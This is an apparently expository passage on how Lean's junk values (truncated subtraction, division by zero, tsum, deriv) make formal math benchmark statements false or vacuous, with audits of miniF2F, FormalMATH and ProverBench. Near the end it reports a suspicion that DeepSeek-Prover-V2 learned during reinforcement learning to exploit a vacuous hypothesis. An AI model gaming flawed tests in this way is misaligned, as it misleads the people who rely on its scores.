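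Adding a guard is the wrong repair for the problem about days. The subtraction t² − 12t is exact in ℕ if 12t ≤ t², which holds only for t = 0 and t ≥ 12, so no day from 1 to 6 satisfies the guard. Adding it makes the hypotheses contradictory, and the same proof would show that P = 160 exactly when t = 3. But a program that only looked for the missing guard would stop reporting the subtraction.

Adding the guard `4 * b ≤ b^2` to problem 5164 still leaves the statement false, but for a different reason. The guard excludes b = 1, 2 and 3, which are the values that should put 1 and 2 into N.

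In both cases, the difference is negative in ordinary mathematics, and the problem needs that negative value. A guard on a subtraction is appropriate only if the result is never meant to be negative in the source. Reordering the terms sometimes makes the guard unnecessary. For example, `t^2 + 180 - 12 * t` is exact for every natural t, because t² + 180 is always larger than 12t.

The guard also has to go in the right place. Under "for all", it is a hypothesis, joined to the claim by `→`. Under "there exists", it is part of what the solver must establish, joined by `∧`. The difference is easy to see with 1/x = 0:

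- `∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0` is false, as it should be.
- `∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → 1 / x = 0` is true. At x = 0 the guard fails, so the implication holds automatically.

The second version has a guard on the right variable and still allows the input that the guard was meant to exclude.

A misspelt variable name can also disable a guard. Lean's `autoImplicit` feature, which is on by default, may add an undeclared name to the theorem as a new variable. A guard on the misspelt variable would then leave the intended one unrestricted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning `autoImplicit` off in benchmark files, because otherwise a variable misspelt by a model passes the type check.

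### Stating a relation instead of a value

The last row of the table introduces P as a natural number that satisfies P + 12t = t² + 180. This keeps the source's name P and avoids subtraction. It works because the equation has a solution in ℕ on each of the six days; on a day without one, the statement would have been vacuous.

Relations are most useful for sums, derivatives and integrals, where no simple condition on the inputs guarantees that the result exists. `HasSum f s` means that the series with terms f converges to s. `∑' n, f n` is a number whether the series converges or not. For the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the two forms disagree:

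- `∑' n : ℕ, 1 / ((n : ℝ) + 1) = 0` is a theorem in Lean.
- `HasSum (fun n : ℕ => 1 / ((n : ℝ) + 1)) 0` is false.

For derivatives, consider the problem of finding where |x² − 1| has derivative 0. The graph is flat at x = 0 and has sharp corners at x = 1 and x = −1. The answer is therefore x = 0, but `deriv` also returns 0 at the corners:

- `∀ x : ℝ, deriv (fun y : ℝ => |y^2 - 1|) x = 0 ↔ x = 0` is false.
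- `∀ x : ℝ, HasDerivAt (fun y : ℝ => |y^2 - 1|) 0 x ↔ x = 0` is true.

A solver who proves the relation has to show both that the result exists and that it has the stated value, as on paper.

In Lean, the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 is 0 because 1/x is not integrable there. An author can exclude such cases by asserting `IntervalIntegrable` for the function and the interval, as well as the equation for the integral.

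Neither `HasSum` nor integrability suits a series or an integral that converges only in a particular order. The alternating series for log 2 needs a statement about its partial sums:

`Filter.Tendsto (fun N => ∑ n ∈ Finset.range N, (-1 : ℝ)^n / (n + 1)) Filter.atTop (nhds (Real.log 2))`

This means that the sum of the first N terms approaches log 2 as N grows. Each partial sum has finitely many terms, so it has no junk value. The integral of sin(x)/x over the positive reals can be stated the same way, as the limit of integrals from 0 to R as R grows.

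Relations also help with smallest and largest elements. Van Doorn's nested supremum of the reals below −3 equals 0, but `IsLUB {x : ℝ | x < -3} (-3)` correctly states that −3 is the least upper bound. *Formal Conjectures* uses `IsLeast` for questions of the form "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?" and leaves the answer for the solver to supply. If the statement were `answer = sInf {n | P n}`, a solver could give `sInf {n | P n}` as the answer and prove the equation by `rfl`, even if no n had the property. With `IsLeast`, the solver must at least prove that such an n exists.

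The drawback is that a relation is not a number, so it can't appear inside a larger formula. To compare two series, the author has to name their sums:

`HasSum a s → HasSum b t → s ≤ t`

Adding the hypothesis that aₙ ≤ bₙ for every n turns this into the comparison principle, and a divergent series is no longer a counterexample. The author also has to decide whether convergence is part of the claim. `∃ s, HasSum f s ∧ Irrational s` requires the solver to prove that the series converges, whereas `∀ s, HasSum f s → Irrational s` is trivially true if the series diverges.

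### When a guard changes the problem

Adding a guard, like adding any hypothesis, can make a theorem easier to prove, depending on the hypotheses already there. If they imply the guard, it is redundant. If they contradict it, the statement becomes vacuous. Otherwise the guard removes cases, and the author has to check in the source whether the problem was meant to include them.

An Olympiad problem from 1962 has guards of two of these kinds. It appears in miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a version by Harmonic. The main hypothesis is

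√(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2

and the conclusion is that −1 ≤ x and x < 1 − √127/32. Harmonic's version adds three guards, one for each square root:

| Guard | What happens without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 3 | for x > 3, the outer root is of a negative number, so Lean gives 0 and the main hypothesis fails | redundant |
| √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) ≥ 0 | if it is negative, the outer root is again 0 | redundant |
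| −1 ≤ x | x = −6 satisfies the main hypothesis, because Lean evaluates the left side as √3 | necessary |

The necessary guard is also half of the conclusion, so the solver is given that half as a hypothesis. This makes the problem only slightly easier, since on paper that half also follows directly from √(x + 1) being defined. If finding the domain were a real part of the task, the author could state the problem as an equivalence, with the domain conditions and the inequality on the left and the solution set on the right. The solver would then have to prove both directions.

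Convergence is a more serious case. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that a series of nonnegative terms sums to at most 2. Adding `Summable f` as a hypothesis rules out the junk value, but it also lets the solver assume what may be the hardest part of the proof. The author should put summability in the conclusion instead, as `Summable f ∧ ∑' n, f n ≤ 2`. This is harder to prove than the bound alone and closer to the informal problem.

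A source sometimes includes a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, an exercise in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. One Lean version omits the assumption that V is finite-dimensional. The theorem is still true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space serves as U. The existence of complements follows from the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the omission an error that invalidates the theorem, but the hypothesis is needed only to match the textbook's scope.

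### Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a good model because its guard changes nothing and is still worth having. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and the statement to Mathlib. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces the definition, which makes three assumptions about a complex number s:

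- `riemannZeta s = 0`, so s is a zero of the zeta function
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, which rules out the known zeros −2, −4, −6, …
- `s ≠ 1`, the guard

The conclusion is `s.re = 1 / 2`, meaning that the real part of s is 1/2.

The statement uses several of the techniques above. It uses `n + 1` to describe the zeros at negative even integers, so it needs neither subtraction nor a separate condition to exclude `n = 0`. Since `s` is complex, Lean converts `n` to a complex number before multiplying. The `1 / 2` on the right is one half rather than the natural-number quotient 0, because `s.re` is a real number.

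At the excluded point, zeta has the junk value (γ − log 4π)/2, which is about −0.977. It can't be 0 because the numerator is negative: γ is less than 1, and log 4π is greater than 1 because 4π is greater than e.

The hypothesis `riemannZeta s = 0` is therefore already false at s = 1, so the version without the guard is equivalent to the version with it. According to *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Mathlib also has a theorem that ζ(s) is nonzero whenever the real part of s is at least 1, which covers this point.

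The guard lets a reader understand the statement without knowing any of this, and it protects the statement if a later version of Mathlib changes the junk value to 0. The community checked this statement in November 2026. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem in Levent Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`.

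### Instructions for models that write Lean

Models now write many formal statements, and developers have begun to put this kind of advice into prompts. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, give unusually specific rules. Their system, Hilbert, uses a general-purpose model to divide a theorem into subgoals, which are smaller statements that together imply it. A specialised prover then attempts each subgoal. The prompts for writing and extracting subgoals contain two prohibitions:

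- No subtraction or division between numerals without a type, such as `1 - 3` or `1 / 3`. The model should write `(2 : ℝ) / 3`, for example.
- No `a - b` or `a / b` where a and b are natural-number variables. The model should convert the variables to ℤ, ℚ or ℝ first.

Both rules have an exception for operations that the original theorem requires, since the system may not alter that theorem. If the theorem contains `n - 1` in ℕ, a subgoal about `(n : ℤ) - 1` is useful only if the model can also prove that n is at least 1. The second rule also needs some judgement, because converting to ℤ makes a subtraction exact but not a division.

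The evidence that these arithmetic rules work is limited. Hilbert proved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems and 462 of 660 Putnam problems, but many other features of the system contributed to those results. The ablation studies, which switch off one part of the system at a time, test the division into subgoals and the search for relevant theorems, so they don't isolate the effect of the arithmetic rules.

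Some evidence suggests that the rules are not enough on their own. After four failed attempts at a subgoal, Hilbert uses the general-purpose model to check whether the subgoal is correct. Varambally and colleagues list truncation of natural numbers among the common errors this check finds. Some of these cases may fall under the exception, but the developers evidently still needed a second check.

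A mistake in a subgoal is also less dangerous than one in the theorem itself. Before trying to prove the subgoals, Hilbert has Lean check that they imply the original theorem, which will usually catch a subgoal that truncation has made too weak. A false subgoal wastes computation but can't produce a wrong result. An autoformalizer's output is the theorem itself, so it has no such check and has more to gain from the same rules.

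Hilbert's correctness check would need changes before an autoformalizer could use it. Its prompt includes an instruction to assume the premises are correct and not to check them, so the check could miss the guarded version of the problem about days, where the contradiction is entirely in the premises.

*Formal Conjectures* also gives AI coding assistants written guidance in a file, AGENTS.md. Most recent contributions to the project involve AI tools, and a human who knows both Lean and the subject still has to review each one. The project has not published a comparison of error rates with and without the file. A simple experiment would give a model the same informal problems with and without the rules, then have reviewers count the junk-value errors without knowing which prompt produced each statement. The reviewers would also need to count vacuous statements, since a model that adds guards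 everywhere could make fewer junk-value errors but produce more vacuous statements.

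## Scanning statements automatically, and what scans of benchmarks found

Checking a formal statement by hand takes minutes, which is too slow for FormalMATH's 5,560 problems or for a training set that an autoformalizer produced. A static checker, which looks for risky patterns in a statement without proving it, can do much of the searching. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote twelve checkers and ran them on five benchmarks. They found that unguarded operations are very common, but their results don't show how many of these operations change what a statement means.

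### How the checkers find a missing guard

The checkers inspect the elaborated statement, the full expression that Lean builds from the source text, including the type of every operation. A text search for minus signs would not work well, because `n - k` truncates in ℕ but not in ℤ, and the source text often leaves the type implicit. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) calls a program that inspects elaborated statements a "semantic linter". Mathlib has several, including one that finds declarations without documentation.

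The checkers for arithmetic follow these steps:

1. Lean elaborates the formal statement.
2. The checker goes through every subexpression and looks for risky operations: subtraction in ℕ, division, remainders, inverses, `Int.toNat`, and functions such as the square root and the logarithm.
3. For each one, it sets up the guard as a new goal, using the hypotheses of the statement. The goal is `b ≠ 0` for `a / b`, and `b ≤ a` for `a - b` in ℕ.
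4. It tries to prove the goal with `assumption`, which looks for a matching hypothesis, and with `simp` and `omega`.
5. If every attempt fails, it reports the operation as a finding, with its location and a suggested fix.

Trying to prove the guard is better than searching for it word for word, because the hypotheses may imply it without stating it. If a statement assumes 0 < b, the tactics can derive b ≠ 0. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the tactics prove about 60% of the guards that follow from the hypotheses, and the rest become false alarms. For example, if the problem is to show that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the guard is 1 ≤ n². This is true, but the tactics may well fail to prove it, because `omega` handles only linear arithmetic and n² is not linear.

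According to its documentation, the released tool, *atp checkers*, also tries to prove b = 0 when it cannot prove b ≠ 0. If it succeeds, it changes the finding from "maybe" to "proven". This would happen for `n / (1 / 2)` in ℕ, because the denominator, `1 / 2`, is 0 there.

### One scan, step by step

The divisibility problem about 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ, whose only solution is k = 2 and n = 4, has this formal statement for natural numbers k and n:

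`k > 0 ∧ n > 0 ∧ 7^k - 3^n ∣ k^4 + n^2 ↔ (k = 2 ∧ n = 4)`

A scan for unguarded subtraction goes as follows:

1. Nothing in the statement mentions integers, so Lean gives 7 and 3 the type ℕ and subtracts in ℕ.
2. The checker finds the subtraction `7^k - 3^n`. Divisibility needs no guard.
3. The guard is `3^n ≤ 7^k`.
4. `assumption` finds no such hypothesis, and `simp` has no rule that settles the inequality. `omega` treats 7ᵏ and 3ⁿ as two unrelated unknowns, so it fails too. In fact no tactic could succeed, because the guard is false at k = 1 and n = 2, where it becomes 9 ≤ 7.
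5. The checker reports the subtraction.

The opposite condition, 7ᵏ < 3ⁿ, is not always true either, since it fails at k = n = 1. The finding therefore remains a "maybe", and someone has to work out whether the truncation matters.

Here it does, because the difference at the intended solution becomes 0 instead of −32, which makes the formal statement false. Another of the twelve checkers searches small values for counterexamples, and a search up to 10 would include this one. If the author converts 7ᵏ to an integer first, the finding disappears.

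### What a clean scan can miss

A statement can pass the arithmetic checks because its hypotheses contradict each other. In the guarded version of the problem about days, `assumption` finds `12 * t ≤ t^2` among the hypotheses, which removes the warning, although no day from 1 to 6 satisfies that guard. A separate checker uses `omega` and `simp` to try to prove that the hypotheses are contradictory. It could easily miss this case, because the contradiction involves t².

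The check for division by zero also misses rounding. It doesn't flag `1/2 < n/9`, because both denominators are nonzero. The audit has a separate checker for integer division that rounds, such as `1/4`.

The checkers cover only some of the operations that return junk values. They omit infinite sums, derivatives, integrals, suprema and the functions that measure size or dimension. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes an error caused by a dimension function. The lemma compares the dimensions of two spaces U and V and concludes that V contains a nonzero vector orthogonal to U. The formal version used `Module.finrank`, which is 0 when V is infinite-dimensional. For such V, a hypothesis such as `finrank U < finrank V` becomes `finrank U < 0`, which is never true. The formal lemma therefore covered only finite-dimensional V, although the informal one was more general.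 A test for vacuous statements would not have exposed the problem, because finite-dimensional examples satisfy the hypotheses. The project now compares the dimensions as cardinals.

A scan of the theorem alone also misses operations, such as division, inside the definitions that the theorem uses, so those definitions need their own scan.

### What the audit counted

The audit covered FormalMATH, miniF2F, CombiBench, ProofNet and ProverBench. ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. ProverBench has 325 problems, which the company DeepSeek released with its prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Including different versions of the same benchmark, the audit scanned 13 variants with 10,318 statements in total. It produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a certificate, meaning evidence of a fault that Lean can check. (The paper's text also gives this number as 399.)

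| Type of finding | All 13 variants | FormalMATH alone |
|---|---|---|
| possible division by zero | 1,518 | 1,127 |
| possible truncated subtraction | 796 | 582 |
| function possibly outside its domain | 540 | 351 |
| integer division that may round | 538 | 423 |
| axiom in the problem file | 199 | 0 |
| counterexample | 79 | 55 |
| all findings, including smaller categories | 4,833 | 3,250 |
| findings with a certificate | 398 | 141 |

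The first three rows concern junk values and make up about 59% of all findings. By contrast, half of the certified faults are axioms, all of them in ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, so a false one can make everything provable.

In *ProverBench*, a thread that Rute began in 2025, Alex Meiburg gave an example about a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file declares these two equations as axioms for every linear T. They therefore apply to the zero function, which gives 0 = 3, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. Meiburg estimated that a third of the benchmark used axioms. According to Thomas Zhu, at least some of these axioms came from problems with several parts, where the file assumed the result of part (a) as an axiom for part (b).

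None of this involves junk values. Without the axioms, 199 certified faults remain. Of these, 79 are counterexamples, and the audit's table does not break down the other 120. A counterexample proves that a statement is false, but the cause may be truncation, a missing hypothesis or an error in the original problem. So junk values could account for at most half of the certified faults, and probably account for fewer.

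### Why a finding is not an error

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that dividing 4,833 by 10,318 does not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of these contain the same statements under different splits, so their 74 findings count twice. FormalMATH Lite is a subset of FormalMATH. Counting only one full version of each benchmark leaves 3,839 to 3,973 findings, depending on the version. A single statement can also produce several findings, one for each unguarded operation.

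Many findings are also harmless, and correcting a benchmark can even add to them. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and corrected over 300 formal statements. One of these problems asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

which is 13. The original formal statement had three guards, one for each denominator. Ospanov and colleagues removed them as extra assumptions that the competition had not given its participants. The theorem is still true, because the equation fails whenever a denominator is 0:

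| Denominator that is 0 | Left side in Lean |
|---|---|
| x² − 10x − 29 | −1/80 |
| x² − 10x − 45 | 7/48 |
| x² − 10x − 69 | 1/15 |

The guards therefore follow from the equation, but proving them takes a calculation that `assumption`, `simp` and `omega` are unlikely to complete. A scan would probably report three divisions that it had not reported before.

It is debatable whether the removal made the statement more faithful, since anyone who writes the equation on paper already assumes that the denominators are nonzero. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers described a different convention, which he uses when he formalizes Olympiad problems. If a hypothesis contains a partial function, the formal statement gets another hypothesis that the function's input is in its natural domain. If the conclusion contains one, the solver also has to prove that the input is in the domain. Authors can leave out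 conditions that are obvious enough. This convention matches ordinary mathematics more closely and spares the solver cases that exist only in Lean. In the same thread, Deming Xu described failing to get a DeepSeek model to prove another miniF2F problem, an equation with nested fractions, and blamed the possible zero denominators.

The scans of Kaiyu Yang's version of miniF2F are further evidence that the number of findings is a poor measure of errors. The audit scanned a commit from November 2023 and a later one that includes fixes to the statements. Certified faults fell from 13 to 6, while findings rose from 79 to 135.

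### Filtering false alarms with a language model

To reduce the false alarms, Ammanamanchi and colleagues added a language model that takes the theorem and the warning and assesses whether the guard follows from the hypotheses. The prompts include facts that the tactics may not find, such as that a prime is at least 2, or that x² + c is nonzero when c is positive.

The auditors tested several models on 55 findings from ProverBench that they had labelled by hand. In 42 cases no guard existed, and the other 13 were false alarms. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, 83.3%. That is a modest gain, because keeping every finding would have been right 76% of the time. GPT-5.2, which they then used on the whole benchmark, reached 81.8%. Its errors were mostly of the worse kind:

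| Label | GPT-5.2 kept | GPT-5.2 discarded |
|---|---|---|
| no guard exists | 35 | 7 |
| false alarm | 3 | 10 |

So 7 of the 17 findings the filter discarded from the labelled sample were real. On all of ProverBench, GPT-5.2 reduced 427 findings to 277. If the same proportion held there, about 60 of the 150 discarded findings would be real. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the filter preserved all known true positives, which is hard to reconcile with the seven it discarded from the sample.

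The figures for ProverBench also disagree with the main audit:

| Type of finding | Main audit | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| division by zero | 81 | 187 | 142 |
| truncated subtraction | 7 | 89 | 52 |
| function outside its domain | 19 | 151 | 83 |
| total for these types | 107 | 427 | 277 |

The paper does not explain the difference, but the two counts may come from different versions of the checkers. The model comparison has a similar problem, since it lists 17 false positives for DeepSeek-V3 although the sample contains only 13 false alarms. The 35% reduction is therefore a rough indication of how much reading the filter saves, and the filter also discards some real findings.

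Even a correct label shows only whether a guard exists. By this standard, the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c has a real fault because nothing rules out c = 0, even though the law is still true when c = 0. Xu and colleagues more usefully ask their model whether the formal statement makes a claim at the junk value that the informal problem does not make. This test requires the informal problem, but the filter's prompts contain only the theorem and the warning.

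Models are not yet reliable at that comparison either. In a separate test, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models the informal and formal versions of 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but about seven in ten of its reports were false alarms. Models can also be too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues gave the autoformalizer Herald up to 128 attempts at translating each miniF2F test problem. An automated judge accepted its translations for 97.5% of the problems, while human Lean experts accepted them for 62.7%.

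### What repairs did to the scores

To test the effect on scores directly, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B on 20 statements with certified faults from four datasets. Neither model solved any of them, because the statements were unprovable. After the auditors corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two.

This confirms that faulty statements lower scores, but the paper does not list the types of fault, so the gain cannot be attributed to junk values. The effect on a whole benchmark may also be small. FormalMATH has 55 certified counterexamples, about 1% of its problems. If a prover solved 15% of those problems after correction, its score would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. Correcting faults that have no certificate could raise it further.

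Repairs can also lower scores, because a statement that was too easy becomes harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that pass rates fell when they replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with those from a corrected version, ProofNet#, but they give no figures. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that ProofNet#'s developers found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries.

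Junk values probably explain little of that drop. The four arithmetic checks produced 32 findings on the original ProofNet and 29 on ProofNet#, so most of the repairs must have concerned something else. For example, one textbook exercise is to show that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The formal version omits the requirement that p is prime, so a solver can choose p = 1 and use the trivial subgroup.

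In miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test set. After correction, the best of five provers, Goedel-V2, solved eight of those 13, and the others solved four or five. But Goedel-V2's score on the whole test set fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, because many other statements had been too easy. The audit sorts errors into groups such as simplified goals, helpful assumptions and wrong functions, and does not count errors involving subtraction or division separately. Some of the drop may come from junk values that the repairs introduced, since removing the guards from the equation with three fractions gave provers three more cases to handle.

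Individual statements are easier to trace. One inequality in the prompts of Ammanamanchi and colleagues is

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j), with j running from 1 to n.

The formal version counts from 0 to n − 1, so it includes a division by 0. With n = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the left side is 1. On the right, the first sum is 0 · 1 = 0 and the second is 1/0 = 0. The statement is false, so no prover can prove it. The auditors class this as an indexing error, but a check for division by zero would also find it.

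A cube root made another miniF2F problem false. The problem is to show that if r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. In school mathematics the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's real power function gives 1 for (−8)^(1/3), because it takes the real part of a complex root. In Lean, the "cube root" of r ≈ −143.6 is about 2.618, so r satisfies the hypothesis. But r³ is negative, so the conclusion fails. Ospanov and colleagues proved that the original statement has a negative counterexample. After they corrected the statement, Kimina-Prover solved the problem. The error comes from a different convention for roots rather than a simple default value, and powers are not on the audit's list of risky functions.

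Rounding has also raised a score. A miniF2F test problem about the fourth root of 11 contained the hypothesis

`((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5`

Because the exponent 1/4 rounds down to 0, the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5 and the statement is vacuous. Thomas Zhu reported in Rute's thread that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had used this contradiction in its proof, but Kimina-Prover had not found it. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's prover had learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. Each problem counts for about 0.4 percentage points on the 244-problem test set. Harmonic's version already had the correct exponent, and the Kimina-Prover team accepted Zhu's correction to its version the same day.

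### Other linters and stricter rules

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, is an automated audit that looks for different problems. It checks released proofs for extra axioms and banned tactics, searches for counterexamples, and scores how well each formal statement matches its informal problem. All 635 proofs it examined from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B passed the kernel-level check, although 11 relied on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. The matching score still flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items. A model produces this score by comparing texts, which is a weak way to detect truncation because `t^2 - 12 * t + 180` is written the same way in ℕ and ℤ.

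*Formal Conjectures* has its own linters for subject tags, problem categories and documentation, but it relies on human reviewers, test lemmas and provers to find arithmetic errors.

The idea of a linter for arithmetic is older than the 2026 audit. In *why doesn't this fail?*, a thread that rzeta0 began in 2024, Damiano Testa suggested a "beginner's linter" that would mark subtraction and division on natural numbers and explain Lean's conventions. Another participant showed a stricter method, which is to switch off the minus sign for natural numbers:

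`attribute [-instance] instSubNat`

After this line, Lean rejects `3 - 5` but still accepts `(3 - 5 : Int)`. Riccardo Brasca objected that Lean then also rejects `5 - 3`. It would also have to reject `n - 1`, even when n is positive. In 2025 Zhu proposed a similar ban on division in ℕ and ℤ for statements that language models write.

A ban like this would be impractical inside Mathlib, where correct subtractions of natural numbers are common. It makes more sense for an autoformalizer, which can try again after an error. One correct formal statement in the audit's prompts takes a product over `Finset.Icc 1 (n - 1)`, the numbers from 1 to n − 1. Without subtraction, a model could write the same range as `Finset.Ico 1 n`, which excludes n.

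## Testing a statement by trying to prove and disprove it

A static checker can find the operations that might return a junk value, but someone still has to work out whether they matter. Lean can help, because an author can usually write a suspicion about a formal statement as another formal statement and try to prove it. These tests run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Test | Warning sign | What a clean result shows |
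|---|---|---|
| evaluate the statement at small inputs | an instance is false, or its truth changes in a larger number system | those inputs are fine |
| run cheap tactics | a supposedly hard problem falls at once | very little |
| derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | Lean accepts a proof of `False` | very little, unless some example satisfies the hypotheses |
| prove the negation | Lean accepts the disproof | very little |
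| prove companion facts | an easy fact turns out to be false | the definitions behave correctly in those cases |

Most of the clean results are weak evidence because a prover can fail to find a proof that exists.

### Small inputs and cheap tactics

Consider the problem of finding every positive integer n for which n − 3 divides n + 3. Since n + 3 = (n − 3) + 6, the number n − 3 has to divide 6, which gives n = 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. A careless translation would be

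`∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n - 3 ∣ n + 3 ↔ n ∈ ({1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9} : Finset ℕ))`

Lean's `decide` tactic evaluates statements that a finite computation can settle. This statement covers infinitely many n, but adding the condition n < 20 lets `decide` check every case, and it reports that the restricted statement is false. The statement fails at n = 1 and n = 2, where Lean computes n − 3 as 0, and 0 divides neither 4 nor 5. In the integers, it holds at both values because −2 divides 4 and −1 divides 5. Running the same check in both ℕ and ℤ is a quick way to find truncation.

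`decide` is no use for most statements about real numbers, but an author can substitute particular numbers and simplify with `norm_num`. For a statement about series, the equivalent of a small input is a divergent series, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

The next test is to run `simp`, `norm_num`, `omega` and `aesop` (a general search tactic) on the whole statement. If the statement begins with "there exists", the script should also try 0 and 1 as the witness (the object the proof supplies). If a hypothesis begins with "for all", the script should apply it to 0. These checks usually take seconds per statement, so they suit a large training set.

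A quick success is suspicious only if the problem was supposed to be hard, and junk values may not be the cause. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give the example of finding all real x with x² − 4 = 0. In one translation, the task is to prove that some set S contains exactly the solutions, so a prover can supply the set {x | x² − 4 = 0} without finding 2 and −2. To check whether a junk value is responsible, the person formalizing the problem can add the missing guard, or change the type, and run the script again.

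### Contradictions and counterexamples

To check whether the hypotheses are contradictory, one can replace the conclusion with `False` and run the same tactics, then a prover if they fail. FormalMATH problem 48 fails this test because the script proves `False` by applying the problem's hypothesis to n = 0.

Proving that some example satisfies all the hypotheses rules out a contradiction among them. The example should also keep every operation in the hypotheses within its natural domain. In Lean, x = 0 satisfies the hypothesis 1/x = 0, but on paper no number does, so this example would hide that the informal version is vacuous.

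Disproving the statement itself usually takes more search. The negation of `∀ n, H n → C n` is `¬ ∀ n, H n → C n`, and proving it takes only one n that satisfies H but not C. Trying to prove `∀ n, H n → ¬ C n` instead is a mistake, because that requires C to fail for every n that satisfies H. But if a prover can prove both that version and the original, no n satisfies H and the original is vacuous.

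When a prover finds a counterexample, the informal problem determines the repair:

- If the problem excludes that input, the formal statement needs a guard.
- If the problem includes it and the claim holds there on paper, Lean's arithmetic differs from what the author intended. The author should change the type, convert the inputs or rearrange the formula.
- If the claim also fails there on paper, the source or the stated answer is wrong.

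In the divisibility example, n = 1 is a positive integer and a genuine solution, so the author should convert n to an integer before subtracting. The guard `3 ≤ n` would also make the statement true, but would exclude two of the six solutions.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that searching for disproofs takes fewer resources with a model that writes ordinary mathematical prose than with a formal theorem prover. An auditor could also search in prose and use Lean only to confirm the counterexamples.

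### Companion facts

A flaw in a definition may not show up when a prover attempts the main theorem, especially if that theorem is an open problem. It is easier to test the definition on simple facts that must hold if it is correct. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to prove such facts for each new definition. The project now has 2,144 test statements and 608 statements about the basic behaviour of definitions, which together make up 36.4% of the repository.

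The project's faulty definition of polynomial growth, which only finite groups satisfied, would have failed the test "the integers have polynomial growth". Testing 1 + x would have exposed the error in the definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients. Both tests use an ordinary example that the definition should include. An author should also test an example that the definition should exclude, because a definition that a junk value has made too broad will pass every test of an example it should include.

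Solved cases of a conjecture can also serve as companion facts. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size 4k, and have proved it for k up to 166. If a prover disproved the formal version of one of these cases, the definition would probably be wrong.

### Reading the proof that a prover returns

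An accepted proof may show how the prover used a flaw in the statement. The best places to look are the choice of a witness (`use 0` or `⟨0, …⟩`), a hypothesis applied to 0, a case split such as `by_cases h : x = 0`, and `exfalso`. Unused hypotheses are another clue. For instance, the four-step proof of Erdős problem 480 never uses the hypothesis that the terms lie between 0 and 1.

Certain Mathlib lemmas also point to junk values:

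| Operation | Lemmas that give its junk value |
|---|---|
| division, inverse and remainder | `div_zero`, `inv_zero`, `Nat.div_zero`, `Nat.mod_zero` |
| subtraction in ℕ | `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le` |
| conversion from ℤ to ℕ | `Int.toNat_of_nonpos` |
| square root and logarithm | `Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos`, `Real.log_zero`, `Real.log_neg_eq_log` |
| derivative and integral | `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt`, `MeasureTheory.integral_undef` |
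| infinite sum and product | `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable`, `tprod_eq_one_of_not_multipliable` |
| supremum in ℝ | `Real.sSup_empty`, `Real.sSup_of_not_bddAbove` |
| number of elements | `Set.Infinite.ncard`, `Nat.card_eq_zero_of_infinite` |

Many of these lemmas don't appear in the text of a proof because `simp` applies them automatically. Replacing `simp` with `simp?` makes Lean list the lemmas it used.

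Finding one of these lemmas is inconclusive by itself, because Mathlib's own proofs use some of them to cover the case of a zero denominator. For example, the proof of the law a · a / a = a uses `inv_zero` for the case a = 0, so any proof that cites this law depends on `inv_zero` indirectly. Their absence is also inconclusive, since the proof of the false counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is just `rfl`, which names no lemma.

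In the 2023 thread that Voss began, Eric Wieser argued that division by zero matters in a statement but not in its proof. Paulson's argument about conservative definitions supports this, so a proof that uses a lemma from the table only suggests that the statement may be faulty. To find out, the reader has to trace the lemma back to an operation in the statement, work out which input made the lemma apply, and check whether the informal problem includes that input.

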